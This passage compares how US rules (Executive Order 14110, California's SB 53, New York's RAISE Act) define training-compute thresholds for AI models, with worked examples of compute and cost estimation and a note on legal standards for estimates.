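American rules have mostly used 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced that threshold in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws.

| | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
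| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost |
| Operations that count | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Later training | Not specified | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count | Not specified |
| Planned training | Covered | Covered | Covered for some duties |
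| Error margin | None | None | None |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that would bring it closer to SB 53. Anyone applying the law should therefore use the amended definitions rather than the ones in the table.

All three rules apply to developers before training is finished, so a developer needs an estimate based on its plans, as in the EU. SB 53, for example, covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and revenue is much easier to check than training compute.

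The same model can have different totals in California and the EU. Suppose a developer uses 9e25 FLOP to train a model and 2e25 to generate private synthetic data for it. The model's cumulative compute under the EU guidelines is 1.1e26. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the model's total in California may be only 9e25, which is below the threshold. California's definition also counts integer operations, which could widen it, but this makes little difference as long as developers train with floating-point numbers.

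A cost condition like the one New York originally passed adds another uncertain quantity. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million H100-hours, which costs $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below $1.44, a model exactly at the compute threshold would cost less than $100 million and the law wouldn't cover it. An estimator would have to calculate the probability that the model meets both conditions, preferably by simulation, because larger runs cost more and so the two conditions aren't independent.

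The executive order also had a threshold for computing clusters, set at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed. A rule based on peak speed doesn't require an estimate of utilisation, but it only measures what a company could train.

Without a stated margin, it is unclear how accurate American developers' estimates must be. A developer with an estimate of 9.5e25 could reasonably follow the EU's practice and document its method and uncertainties. If a dispute reached an American civil court, a claim would usually have to be shown to be more likely true than not. An outside estimate with symmetric errors on a log scale would meet that standard if its central value were above 1e26, however wide its range. But a court might well hesitate to rely on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten, and would probably decide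 the case on the developer's own records.
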